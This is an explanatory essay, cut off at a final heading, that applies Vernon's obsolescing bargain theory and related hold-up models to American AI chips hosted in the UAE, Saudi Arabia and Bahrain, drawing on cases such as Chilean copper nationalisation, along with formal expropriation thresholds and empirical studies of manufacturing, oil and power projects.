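# The obsolescing bargain and leverage over AI chips hosted in the Gulf

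## Sunk investment and host leverage

The obsolescing bargain is a theory about how the terms between a foreign investor and a host government change over the life of a project. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, set it out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), mainly with mines and oil fields in mind. Before spending anything, an investor can take its money to another country, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the investor has built a mine, it cannot move the mine, so the government gains leverage and can ask for more. Leverage here means the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to end or worsen the deal.

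The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Bahrain now host, or plan to host, data centres full of advanced AI chips from American companies, and Vernon's theory may not apply to them. A mine cannot be moved, and AI chips are also hard to remove from a country whose government objects. But a mine can stay valuable for decades, while a data centre's operator has to buy new chips within a few years to keep up with competitors elsewhere. The American companies that sell the best chips need the US government's permission to ship them.

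### How the terms come to be reopened

Vernon started from a mismatch between multinational companies, which plan across many countries and answer to shareholders, and governments, which answer to citizens inside one border. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, follows this idea through three of Vernon's books and finds that it hardly changed in nearly thirty years. Vernon continued to think that both institutions were legitimate and that friction between them was inevitable.

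A host country and a foreign investor can clash over a deal that benefits both. Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* distinguishes absolute gains, the money each side makes, from relative gains, each side's share of the total. Both sides make money, or they would not sign. Their shares depend on bargaining power, which changes in steps.

At entry the company is the stronger party. Nobody yet knows whether the deposit will be profitable. Few firms have the capital and skill to find out, and those that do can choose among several countries, so the government offers low taxes and long concessions to attract one.

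Once a mining company has built its shafts, smelters and railways, the money it spent on them is a sunk investment, because it cannot move them or resell them for near their cost. The company will then accept terms it would have rejected before building, as long as the mine still earns more than it costs to run. When a government takes advantage of this to demand a better deal, economists call it hold-up.

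Success weakens the company's position, and the government begins to ask, in the words Vernon gave it, "What have you done for me lately?" If the mine earns far more than either side expected and the profits go to shareholders abroad, the original terms start to look too generous, because the risk that justified them has gone. By then local engineers and managers have learned the trade, and local firms may be able to run the mine themselves.

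Once a foreign company has sunk its investment, the host government may do anything from raising taxes to expropriating the project completely. The changes that give the host leverage need not all occur together, which matters for chips. A Gulf company can learn to run a data centre in a few years, but learning to make the chips is much harder.

### Copper in Chile

The best-known application of the theory is Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975), a study of Chile and the two American companies that dominated its copper industry, Anaconda and Kennecott. Chile's share of the companies' pre-tax profits rose from 16% in 1930 to 28% in 1940, 58% in 1950 and 69% in 1955, according to a table by Vernon that Moran reprinted in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*.

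Until 1939, copper companies in Chile paid only token taxes, according to *The American Copper Companies and the Chilean Government, 1920-1967* (Mamalakis, 1967). For most of that time nitrate exports filled the treasury, but the nitrate trade collapsed in the 1930s. A new left-of-centre government then turned to copper because it needed dollars and did not want to tax the landowners. Over the next fifteen years, Chile raised taxes on the mines and also used exchange rates, import duties and depreciation allowances against them.

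By the early 1950s the Chilean government was taking a bigger share of a declining copper industry. The mines' output had fallen substantially since 1944, and Chile's share of world production had shrunk to 13%, from 44% in the 1860s. So in 1955 Chile changed its tax law. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the new law replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a rate of 75% at low output, which dropped towards 50% as a company doubled production. On paper, this raised the tax on a company that did not increase production. But Time's *Chile*, a magazine report that appears to describe the same law, put the old burden at 85% of operating income once fixed selling prices and exchange-rate penalties were counted.

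Chile then sought ownership of the mines. The copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the Chilean left argued that Chile would have kept the whole windfall if it had owned its mines. In 1967 the government bought 51% of Kennecott's mine, El Teniente. Kennecott continued to manage the mine and lent the joint company $80 million to expand. Anaconda refused to sell at the time, but gave in in 1969 and sold 51% of its two largest mines at book value, the value in the company's accounts.

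In July 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines outright. President Salvador Allende's government offered book value minus "excessive profits", defined as whatever the companies had earned above 12% of book value a year since 1955. By this formula, the companies owed Chile about $390 million for the three main mines. Edwards recalculates the compensation using the mines' expected future earnings and finds that Chile should have paid something for all three, even after deducting excessive profits.

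Accounts differ on how much Kennecott recovered. Edwards says that it, like Anaconda, received nothing. Eden and colleagues, citing Moran's work, report that it recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside and outside Chile. Most likely, Edwards describes the official award, while Eden and colleagues describe what the company eventually got back by other routes. If so, an investor can limit its losses by ensuring that a seizure would also hurt others.

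Chile's experience over forty years fits Vernon's theory well, but 1955 fits it less easily. The companies had sunk their money into the mines decades earlier, so by the theory the government should have been pressing harder than ever. Instead it eased the terms because it wanted new investment, which the companies were free to withhold. A government also gains less leverage from owning a mine when its customers can buy from someone else. The journalist Norman Gall reports Moran's view that Chile took over its mines just as new mines elsewhere and the end of exceptional wartime demand were turning a world shortage of copper into a glut.

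### Squeezing without seizing

Most of the shift in profits had happened by 1955, without any change of ownership, though the events of 1971 are better known. This is creeping expropriation, in which a government gradually takes an investment's value through taxes, tariffs, permits or rules but leaves the investor in formal possession. Outright seizure is much rarer. Edwards cites a count of 16 mining expropriations worldwide in the 1960s.

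Governments have good reason to renegotiate terms gradually rather than seize an investment. A government that seizes a mine has to run it, find buyers and bear the losses when prices fall. Moran argued that when the host does not control the hard part of an industry, a takeover only destroys the country's income from it, so the government does better to negotiate higher taxes while the company stays and expands.

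A host government could put the same pressure on a data centre by raising its electricity tariff, reserving some of its computing capacity for local users at a set price, or delaying permits for the next building. None of these requires force, so anyone who looks only for confiscated chips is likely to miss hold-up in the Gulf.

### When the investor keeps bringing technology

The scholars who developed the theory allowed for an exception, and the argument about Gulf chips depends largely on it. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) summarises the exception as holding that the bargain need not decay if the company can keep supplying the host with new investments. Factories fit this description better than mines because they tend to be smaller and easier to move, and the knowledge behind them is harder to copy. In Mexico's car industry the usual order was reversed.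 The government was strongest before the foreign manufacturers arrived, when they wanted access to its market, and it remained dependent afterwards on the technology they kept transferring.

Moran offered a more general rule for telling the cases apart. The advantage lies with whoever controls the stage of an industry, from extraction through processing to sale, that newcomers find hardest to enter. In copper and oil at that time, this was production, which happened on the host's soil. In aluminium it was refining, which takes enormous amounts of capital and electricity, so Jamaica and Guinea had weak bargaining positions despite their rich ore. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines after the 1952 revolution but still had to send the ore to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled.

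By this rule, the Gulf states look more like Bolivia than Chile. Designing and manufacturing advanced chips is the hardest stage to enter, and none of the three countries does it. They control land, electricity, permits and large amounts of capital. The comparison would weaken if electricity became scarcer than chips, because the Gulf states would then control the scarce stage.

A promise of future technology protects an investor only if the host cannot get equivalent technology elsewhere and believes that the investor would stop deliveries. Economists later formalised this as a self-enforcing contract, which holds because each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

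### The Gulf setting

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the enormous numbers of simple calculations involved in training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 of 2022 and the later GB300, and contract manufacturers, chiefly in Taiwan, make them. Operators link thousands of them in a single data centre, which needs a lot of power and cooling. The US government treats the most advanced accelerators as strategic goods. It restricted their sale to China in 2022 and extended the licence requirement to more countries in 2023, including all three Gulf hosts, partly out of concern that China would obtain the chips, or the use of them, through other countries. The rules also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology. Delivering these chips to the Gulf therefore requires a US licence or an exemption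 from one.

The hosts act largely through state-backed companies. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, founded in 2018, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Core42 is its cloud and computing subsidiary. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, including data centres and AI companies abroad. Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 to build data centres and AI services. Bahrain has no company on this scale, though Amazon's cloud business has run data centres there since 2019. These companies complicate Vernon's picture, in which a foreigner owns an asset on the host's land. In the Gulf the host often pays for the chips itself, though ownership varies by site and the contracts matter. Once the host has paid, its own money is sunk, and the supplier is the one who can raise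 the price of spare parts, software and the next delivery.

### Two predictions

One prediction, taken directly from Vernon, is that the hosts gain leverage as chips accumulate. Each new data hall increases what the American companies would lose in a dispute and how many of their customers depend on computing in the Gulf. Local staff learn to run the equipment. Washington has fewer ways to recover the chips once it has allowed their export. Gulf governments have gained leverage this way before, over Western companies with oil concessions.

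The rival prediction is that leverage moves to the suppliers as chips age. A government that takes over a data centre gets the chips already there but risks losing future deliveries. If, for illustration, a stock of chips loses 30% of its earning power each year, about a third of it is left after three years without a delivery. A mine that loses 3% a year would still have more than nine-tenths. A host has more to lose from a halt in deliveries when its chips decline faster, and a larger stock only raises the cost of replacing them.

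"The suppliers" here means both the companies and the US government, whose aims can differ. A company that has built in the Gulf may want more chips there when Washington wants to hold them back. In that case, a host's leverage over the company is useful only to the extent that the company can influence Washington.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice between the two predictions.

| Evidence | Favours the hosts | Favours the suppliers |
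|---|---|---|
| Prices of older chips | Rents and resale prices hold up for many years | Prices drop soon after a new generation ships |
| Contracts | American companies own the chips and bear the loss in a dispute | The host has paid, and the supplier can withdraw software and support |
| Export rules | Washington approves large volumes in advance and cannot easily reverse the approval | Washington approves deliveries in stages and can halt the next one |
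| Alternatives | The host can buy comparable chips elsewhere, or the suppliers lack other sites with enough power | The suppliers can quickly place the chips in another country |
| Later deals | The host wins looser conditions or more control as its stock grows | The host accepts tighter conditions, or pays more, to keep deliveries coming |

The last row comes closest to a direct test, since the theory concerns changes in terms over time, but it is easy to misread. A host may win better terms because a new administration in Washington has different aims, not because of the chips already in the country. A record with no seizures or public threats also fits both predictions, because a host with strong leverage may get what it wants without resorting to either, while a host with no leverage would have no reason to try them.

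## Formal models: when does a host gain by breaking the deal?

A host can win better terms by threatening to break a deal only if it would be better off carrying out the threat. Economists have modelled that decision, mostly for a foreign company that owns a mine or a factory. Applying the same reasoning with different numbers shows how much it matters how quickly the asset ages.

### Hold-up before and after the investment

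*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the press and its running costs. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500 a day. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, to just over $3,500, and the printer will still do better to accept than to switch.

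The printer can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper with no other press nearby loses a lot if it misses a day, so the printer can claim a breakdown and ask for more money. The exposed party is the one that would find the other harder to replace, whether or not it owns the machine.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that the obsolescing bargain is a case of hold-up. Before a mining company invests, either side can walk away without loss, so two equally good bargainers split the profit evenly. Once it has invested, the company loses its investment if talks break down. Suppose, for illustration, that the profit is 100 and the company has spent 40. If talks fail, the host gets nothing and the company loses 40. Splitting the gain from agreement evenly now gives the host 70 and the company 30, instead of 50 each. In their model, the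 host also comes to want a larger share as it develops, even if prices stay constant.

Mining companies try to protect themselves with stability clauses, which typically freeze taxes and other rules for 20 to 60 years. But no court in London or New York can impose a heavy penalty on a sovereign state. Mongolia's 1997 mining law provided for such guarantees, but the country introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006. Two companies in the same country, such as a printer and a publisher, could avoid the problem by merging, but a company cannot merge with a state. A joint venture does not solve the problem either, according to Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, because the host can threaten the venture's right to operate and demand more of its shares.

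They have more confidence in bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments typically agree to send investment disputes to international arbitration, though such treaties have not prevented every expropriation. Treaties may also leave hosts worse off as a group. In one example, ten countries get 10 each if none of them signs and 9 each if all do. Once two have signed, a country that holds out gets only 8, so the rest sign too. For chips, a treaty could protect an American company's data centre from a Gulf government, but it would not ordinarily oblige Washington to license the next shipment.

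### A contract that no court enforces

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, ask what can hold a deal together when nobody can enforce it. In each period of their model, the company decides how much to invest and chance determines how good the year is. The host then either takes its agreed part of the output or keeps everything. If it keeps everything, the company never invests again. In a known final period the host would always keep everything, and a company that foresaw this would never start. A deal is therefore possible only if the relationship has no fixed end, and the host sticks to it as long as

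this year's agreed payment + the present value of all later payments ≥ this year's whole output.

Investment starts too low because each extra dollar gives the host more to take, and the company cannot yet offer enough future income to outweigh that gain. Delaying payments to the host helps. As the promised payments come closer, they are worth more to the host, so it loses more by breaking the deal and the company can safely invest more. In the simplest version of the model, the host gets nothing in the early years, while investment rises in steps and never falls.

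Thomas and Worrall give a numerical example in which good and bad years are equally likely and both sides value a dollar next year at 87.5 cents today. Their formulas imply that investment starts at about a quarter of the efficient level, meaning the level that maximises total profit, and reaches that level after three good years. Over that time, the value of the host's expected income doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 in the model's units, while the company's expected profits fall from 5.6 to 4.4.

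The company's returns therefore fall, as Vernon said they would, even though new investment arrives every year. Thomas and Worrall conclude that the obsolescing bargain applies to manufacturing as well as to mines, despite the counterexample of Mexico's car industry. In their model, however, both sides foresee the rising payments and agree to them at the start, so neither is held up. A Gulf host whose terms improve over the years may likewise be collecting what its suppliers always expected to give, so better terms alone do not prove that it has gained leverage.

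Some companies do hold back investment in this way. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. An executive explained that the company wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

### How ageing changes the calculation

In the basic version of Thomas and Worrall's model, equipment wears out in a single period, so a host that breaks the deal gets only one year's output. In a later version, the equipment lasts and the host takes it over. A simpler calculation, in which all the numbers are assumed, illustrates the effect of ageing alone.

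Suppose a stock of equipment earns R a year after paying for resupply, meaning the new equipment and parts that keep it up to date. A host that stays in the deal receives a share s of that income for ever. At a discount rate r, this is worth sR/r today, so at 10% it is worth ten times the yearly payment. A host that breaks the deal takes the whole income, but deliveries stop and the income decays at a rate δ. That is worth R/(r + δ). Breaking the deal pays when

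R/(r + δ) > sR/r, which is the same as s < r/(r + δ).

With r at 10%, the threshold is 77% for a mine whose income decays by 3% a year. The decay rate for chips is uncertain, but the threshold is 40% if their income decays by 15% a year and 22% if it decays by 35%.

The threshold also measures leverage. A host that receives less than this share can credibly threaten to break the deal, and to keep the deal, the supplier must raise the host's share to about the threshold. The mine's host can push for 77% of the income, compared with only 22% for the host of the fast-ageing chips. By this measure, Chile could still have gained in 1955 by taking the rest of the copper profits, since its 69% share was below the mine's threshold.

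Growth lowers the threshold further. If resupply makes the stock's income grow at a rate g, with g below r, staying in the deal is worth sR/(r − g), and the threshold becomes (r − g)/(r + δ). Growth of 5% a year halves it, to 11% for the fast-ageing chips. If the host came to believe that its stock would stop growing, the threshold would rise back to 22% at once, even though nothing had happened to the chips it already had.

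The basic formula also understates what the host gains by breaking the deal. R is the income left after paying for new chips. A host that has been cut off no longer buys them, so at first it keeps more than R. Suppose the stock earns 35% of its purchase price each year after paying for resupply, which costs δ times the purchase price a year. The threshold for fast-ageing chips then doubles to 44%, while the mine's rises only to 84%. If the equipment earned just 10%, the same return the money could earn elsewhere, the threshold would be 100% in every case, because new chips would be worth only what they cost and a host would lose nothing by going without them. The threat to stop deliveries is therefore strong only if the next chips will be worth much more than they cost.

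| Host's share below which breaking the deal pays (assumed numbers, r = 10%) | Mine, δ = 3% | Chips, δ = 15% | Chips, δ = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 77% | 40% | 22% |
| Income grows 5% a year with resupply | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| Host saves the cost of resupply | 84% | 57% | 44% |
| Host also earns 0.2R a year from its own buildings and power plants | 72% | 28% | 7% |

*Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) gives a similar condition that also accounts for skill and politics. A government seizes an investment if aP + B − C > tP. Here P is the future profit, t is the tax rate, and a is the fraction of that profit the government could earn by running the business itself. B and C are the political benefits and costs of seizure. If a Gulf host could run a data centre only 60% as profitably as the American operator, the basic threshold for fast-ageing chips would drop from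 22% to 13%.

Low taxes make seizure more likely in this model, because the host has less tax revenue to lose. Shell won very favourable terms for its Sakhalin II gas project in the early 1990s, when Russia's future was uncertain. After a series of disputes, state-controlled Gazprom acquired the project's assets for less than market value. Shotts concludes that a company in such a position may do better to offer a larger share before the government asks for one.

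Some evidence supports ranking mines above other assets. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments expropriate natural resource projects more often than other foreign investments. This does not show that slow ageing is the reason. Opp (2012), in *Expropriation risk and technology*, derives an order of expropriation from how far companies are ahead of governments in technology, and mines may be easier for governments to run.

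### When the host has paid for the site

The analysis so far assumes that the foreign company pays for everything, but Gulf hosts often pay for the buildings, the power plants and even the chips. A host that owns the chips already receives the revenue from them, less whatever it pays its suppliers, so it has little left to seize. It also has more to lose, because a hall built for accelerators is worth far less if the supply of accelerators stops.

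Suppose the host earns 0.2R a year from its buildings and power plants, on top of its share of the chips' income, and this income dwindles along with the chips after a cut-off. The threshold for fast-ageing chips then drops from 22% to 7%. If the income from the buildings and power plants exceeds about 0.29R a year, even a host that gets no share of the chips' income does not gain by breaking the deal. For the mine, the same 0.2R lowers the threshold only from 77% to 72%.

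The supplier can then demand more money, like the printer who claims a breakdown. Suppose a host's site brings in $1 billion a year with its present supplier's chips. Without chips, the host could make $400 million a year by selling the electricity to the national grid and letting the halls for something else. The supplier can raise its charges by nearly $600 million a year before the host would rather shut the data centre. If the host could make $800 million with a second supplier's chips, the first could add only $200 million. These figures are also assumptions, but they illustrate how the supplier's leverage depends on what the host could earn without its chips. A host is therefore less exposed if its gas plant is connected to the grid than if the plant serves only the data centre.

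A supplier that pushed this hard would lose future sales, including sales to other buyers who had watched it happen. Klein and colleagues thought this fear of losing business held many commercial relationships together. It restrains Nvidia more than it restrains the US government, which may want something other than money. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful state that can demand political concessions or ask a foreign company to stop using a rival's technology. The other side complies as long as doing so hurts it less than losing the relationship would. A Gulf host that puts more of its own money into data centres has more to lose from a cut-off, so it would concede more to avoid one.

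Hosts can still have good reason to accept this exposure. In Thomas and Worrall's model, investment starts low because the host cannot credibly promise to leave it alone. A government that sinks billions of its own money into a site makes that promise more credible, and may get chips sooner as a result.

### When a cut-off is a weak threat

All these thresholds assume that deliveries stop for good once the host breaks the deal. But the supplier would lose its sales too, so after a while both sides would gain from making a new deal, and a host that foresees this has less to fear. Thomas and Worrall rework their model so that the worst punishment is a return to the low investment of the early years. Investment still rises over time, but both sides must be more patient for the deal to hold. In a simple case without good and bad years, efficient investment is possible only if both sides value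 a dollar next year at 71 cents or more today, up from 50 cents when the cut-off is permanent.

The Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962 required the US president to suspend aid to any country that expropriated American property and failed to take steps towards compensation within six months. Washington invoked it once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka (then Ceylon) nationalised petrol distribution facilities owned by American oil companies. Having lost its aid, Sri Lanka had nothing more to fear and nationalised nearly all the rest. A supplier that stopped every delivery at the first offence would likewise have nothing left to withhold. Whether a threat to cut off chips is credible depends on Washington's conduct. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that US export controls have already taken frontier AI models away from paying customers, but withdrawing a model is easier than withdrawing installed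 chips.

Cutting off deliveries also works poorly against creeping expropriation. A host that raises its electricity tariff by a tenth takes only a little of the data centre's income, and a supplier that stopped all deliveries in response would lose more than it saved. The thresholds apply only to an outright break, so hosts may be able to take smaller amounts even where seizure would be foolish, as long as each step costs the supplier less than a dispute would.

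A second supplier matters even more. Suppose the host could replace the American chips with others that earned half as much, and kept all of that income. After a break, its income would fall towards 0.5R and stay there. The threshold for fast-ageing chips would rise from 22% to 61%, removing most of the difference between chips and mines. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) point out in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that buyers who expect a threat start building alternatives before anyone makes it, so a supplier can weaken its own position by threatening too often. However, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a second brand of chip helps little if both designers use the same factory, and that switching may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

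The 10% discount rate assumes a fairly patient host. At 25%, which might suit a government that doubted it would stay in power, the threshold for fast-ageing chips is 42%. In the model in *The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti 2018), governments have stronger reasons to expropriate when power changes hands often, since those in office may be gone before the later payments arrive. The Gulf's ruling families have held power for generations and presumably expect to keep it, which should make them patient, though a serious threat to their rule could quickly make them less so.

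In a crisis, even brief control of the chips could be very valuable. A host that receives 40% of the income from fast-ageing chips gets 4R from staying in the deal and about 2.2R from breaking it, so it normally stays. If immediate control brought an extra benefit worth 1.8R, perhaps because a war had made computing scarce, the host would do better to break the deal. Shotts cites evidence that governments nationalise oil companies most often when prices are high, and in Thomas and Worrall's model the temptation is greatest in the best years. The crisis has to be short, because if computing became permanently more valuable, future deliveries would rise in value in the same proportion as the chips in hand, and the threshold would not move.

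## Statistical tests of the theory

Researchers cannot observe bargaining power directly, so they test the theory by measuring something that should change with it. In manufacturing, they usually measure the share of a local subsidiary that its foreign parent owns. If the government wants local partners and the parent wants full control, a parent that keeps full ownership has presumably bargained well. For oil, researchers have counted government takeovers, and for power plants they have compared what investors received with what they were due under their contracts.

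### American factories in 49 countries

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, asked whether Vernon's theory holds outside mines and oil fields. He sent a postal survey to 139 large American manufacturers with factories in developing countries and assembled data on 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries.

A parent company's ownership share cannot exceed 100%, which complicates the statistics. A parent that barely kept full ownership has the same recorded share as one that could have resisted much tougher demands. Kobrin therefore used a Tobit regression, a method designed for outcomes with such a limit.

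He found that bargaining explained ownership well, but that manufacturing had no built-in shift of power towards the host like the one in mining. The host may gain power where the technology is mature and the factory is not part of a global production network. Where the technology keeps changing and companies spread production across countries, the company loses power very slowly, and may even gain it.

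In Kobrin's results, research spending mattered more than global integration, which he measured by the share of a parent company's exports that went to its own affiliates. The two were correlated, and he thought that industries such as computers and electronics were globally integrated because they were research-intensive. Companies did most of this research in their home countries. In 1982 American parent companies spent $37.6 billion on research and development in the United States, while their subsidiaries in developing countries spent $260 million. A government that seized a computer factory would therefore have acquired the current product but little of the research behind the next one.

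Ownership is an imperfect measure of who won the bargaining, because it doesn't show what each side wanted. Kobrin gives the example of a parent company with a 60% share. If the parent wanted 100% and the government wanted it to have 50%, the parent got a fifth of what was in dispute. If they wanted 66% and 40%, it got about three-quarters. Still, ownership in poorer countries did reflect government pressure. In a survey that Kobrin cites, 57% of companies in joint ventures there named such pressure as a motive, compared with 17% in developed countries.

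Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, though allowing for this changed the results little. A more serious problem is that Kobrin compared subsidiaries with one another rather than following each over time. Some remained wholly foreign-owned simply because they had arrived early. Most foreign food companies in Mexico, for example, were there before a 1973 law limited most new foreign holdings to 49%. Kobrin's conclusion about change over time is therefore largely inferred from differences between industries.

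### Foreign companies in India

Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed American, British and other European manufacturers in India over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation, and tested nine possible explanations for how much ownership they kept. Unlike earlier researchers, he accounted for the benefits companies received from the government in return for giving up shares.

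Vachani distinguished the level of foreign ownership from the proportion of its original stake that a company retained. The theory concerns the loss of ownership. If one parent goes from 100% to 60% and another from 50% to 45%, the first still owns more, but it has lost two-fifths of its holding, compared with a tenth for the second. Some factors that earlier studies had linked to high ownership had a weaker or different effect on retention.

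In Vachani's study of India, the bargain did obsolesce, and foreign manufacturers as a group lost ground. This seems to contradict Kobrin, but the two results agree about technology. In India, the manufacturers whose knowledge was hardest to replace lost less ground. Eden and colleagues report that companies in the study with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their original terms.

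Vachani also found that American companies retained a smaller share of their ownership than European ones. Kobrin had studied only American companies and saw no reason to think that nationality affected bargaining power. Vachani's result suggests that it may, although American parents may have cared less about keeping their shares.

India is a single case, and companies had a strong reason to accept its terms because they wanted access to its large market. The Gulf states have much smaller markets, and a data centre there can serve customers abroad. *Political Economy of Foreign Direct Investment in Latin America* warns against generalising from industries that replace imports, because governments and investors bargain over different things when production is for export.

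### When governments nationalise oil

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) examined nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that the result on institutions holds for two measures, constraints on the executive and the level of democracy. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as geology or legal tradition.

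*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, argues that governments nationalise because they cannot credibly promise to leave the company alone and the company cannot credibly promise to pay high taxes. Nationalisation is inefficient, so when oil prices jump, both sides could do better if the company stayed and paid much higher taxes. But the government cannot count on receiving that money, so it nationalises.

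This test examines when governments use their leverage more than where that leverage came from. Oil investments are sunk everywhere, so the data can't be used to compare them with assets that a company could move. The test also counts only takeovers and misses tax increases, through which Chile gained most of its share of copper profits. Many of the takeovers came in the 1970s, when oil prices were high. Kobrin had earlier argued that oil nationalisation spread from country to country. If governments were copying one another, the test may attribute some of the effect of imitation to high prices.

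Gulf rulers face few formal constraints, so the comparison between countries implies that their investors are at higher risk. The comparison within countries is less informative about the Gulf states because their institutions have changed little. That leaves the effect of price, which is consistent with the earlier point that a host is most tempted to break a deal over chips during a short crisis.

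### Private power plants

An independent power project is a privately built plant that sells electricity to the public grid, often through a long contract with a state utility. It is as hard to move as a mine, but it does not extract natural resources. Investors put almost $14 billion into such plants in developing countries in 1998 and only $3 billion in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. *The IPP Experience in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse 2007) describes a Stanford University study of 35 of these projects in thirteen countries.

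Governments reopened most of the contracts, but *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse 2005), an interim report on the study, argues that this is not strong support for Vernon's theory. When the copper price fell, the mining company bore the loss. Power contracts of the 1990s typically put the market risk on the host, which had to pay for a plant's capacity whether or not anyone needed the electricity. After a currency crash and a recession, the host owed more money for power it could not use. It would have had to reopen the contract even if it had no wish to exploit the investor.

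The new terms did not always favour the host. Thailand's contracts put the currency risk on the power companies, but when the baht fell, the government took on part of their losses. The Philippines renegotiated 29 of its 35 contracts, and investors still rated the country favourably. The GVK Jegurupadu plant in India renegotiated its contract three times and still made enough profit to plan an expansion. In Mexico every contract held, but only because the state had taken on the currency and payment risks, and the cost was becoming one of the largest items in its budget.

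Other cases look much more like hold-up. Pakistan delayed permits, imposed new taxes and slowed fuel deliveries. In China, investors in the Miezhouwan plant did not learn that a competing plant existed. After a financial collapse, Argentina converted all its infrastructure contracts from dollars to pesos in 2002, and investors in several industries filed almost thirty arbitration claims. The financial shock was real, but investors also complained about how the government shared out the losses.

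Woodhouse used a structured comparison of cases, not a regression. The researchers chose countries and projects for their variety and rated each project positive, mixed or negative, once for the investors and once for the host. *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse 2006) explains the ratings. Termoceará, a gas-fired plant in Brazil, opened just after an electricity shortage ended and sold little power. Its owners collected a revenue guarantee from the state oil company, Petrobras, for three years, fought Petrobras in court and then sold it the plant, apparently at a modest profit. Woodhouse rated the outcome mixed for the investors and negative for Brazil, at least in the short term.

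These ratings depend on judgement, and in some countries the researchers relied mainly on press reports and published studies. The sample was chosen for variety, so it can't show how common hold-up is, but it does show that a changed contract alone is poor evidence of hold-up. GI Hub, an infrastructure organisation set up by the G20, found that 45% of public-private partnerships in its data had been renegotiated by their tenth year. If a Gulf government reopens a data centre contract, judging whether this is hold-up therefore requires knowing what prompted the change and who gained from it.

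### Is the theory itself out of date?

By the 1990s most governments were competing for foreign investors. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?* (Wint, 2005) cites a United Nations count in which 95% of changes to national investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more liberal. But Wint doubts that this ended disputes in every industry, and the evidence from power plants supports that doubt. Many of the broken power plant contracts date from the same years, so a government can welcome new investors while breaking its contracts with existing ones.

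Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, makes a more basic objection. Vernon described bargaining between a company and a host government, but by 2001 much of the bargaining was between governments. They negotiate directly or through bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and agree on rules that limit what a host and a company can later demand of each other. On this view, a host may decline to demand better terms from a foreign company because it has promised the company's home government not to.

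Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024) point out in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* that such rules can also be renegotiated. Talks between governments matter even more for chips than Ramamurti's account implies, because he was mainly concerned with rules on foreign investment, whereas Washington also controls whether its own companies may deliver them.

Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's emphasis on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumption that power moves only one way. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over taxes, regulation and other policies. The side that comes closer to what it wanted wins each round. Vernon's shift of power towards the host is one possible outcome, which they consider rare.

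Power has sometimes moved back to investors. Eden and colleagues describe how foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving rigs abroad and cancelling investments. Kobrin notes that oil companies also regained some power when drilling moved into deep water and needed more advanced technology. The newer model's drawback is that it can accommodate a shift in either direction. A researcher testing it would have to establish what each side wanted before the talks began, because otherwise almost any result would fit.

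Bhaumik and colleagues add politics inside the host country. In their model, a government maximises

a × (the welfare of its citizens) + (1 − a) × (the private benefits of its elite),

where a lies between 0 and 1 and tends to be higher in democracies. They allow that some autocrats care a great deal about their citizens. The government and the company then split the gain from a deal evenly, as in the earlier model of hold-up.

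Suppose a project is worth 100, the company could earn 30 in another country, and the host could get 10 from another investor. The deal adds 60, which is split equally, so the company ends up with 60 and the host with 40. If a local firm then offers the host 30, the deal adds only 40 and each side gets 50, although the project has not changed. The local firm can have this effect without being more efficient than the company if it is better at rewarding the people in power.

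The framework has no statistical test of its own yet, but it fits the Gulf in one respect. Members of the ruling families run some of the state-backed technology companies, as Sheikh Tahnoon does at G42. The rulers may value a deal that gives such a company control more than one that brings in more revenue. An outsider looking only at revenue could think the host had made a concession when it had got the deal it wanted.

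### Between a computer factory and a power plant

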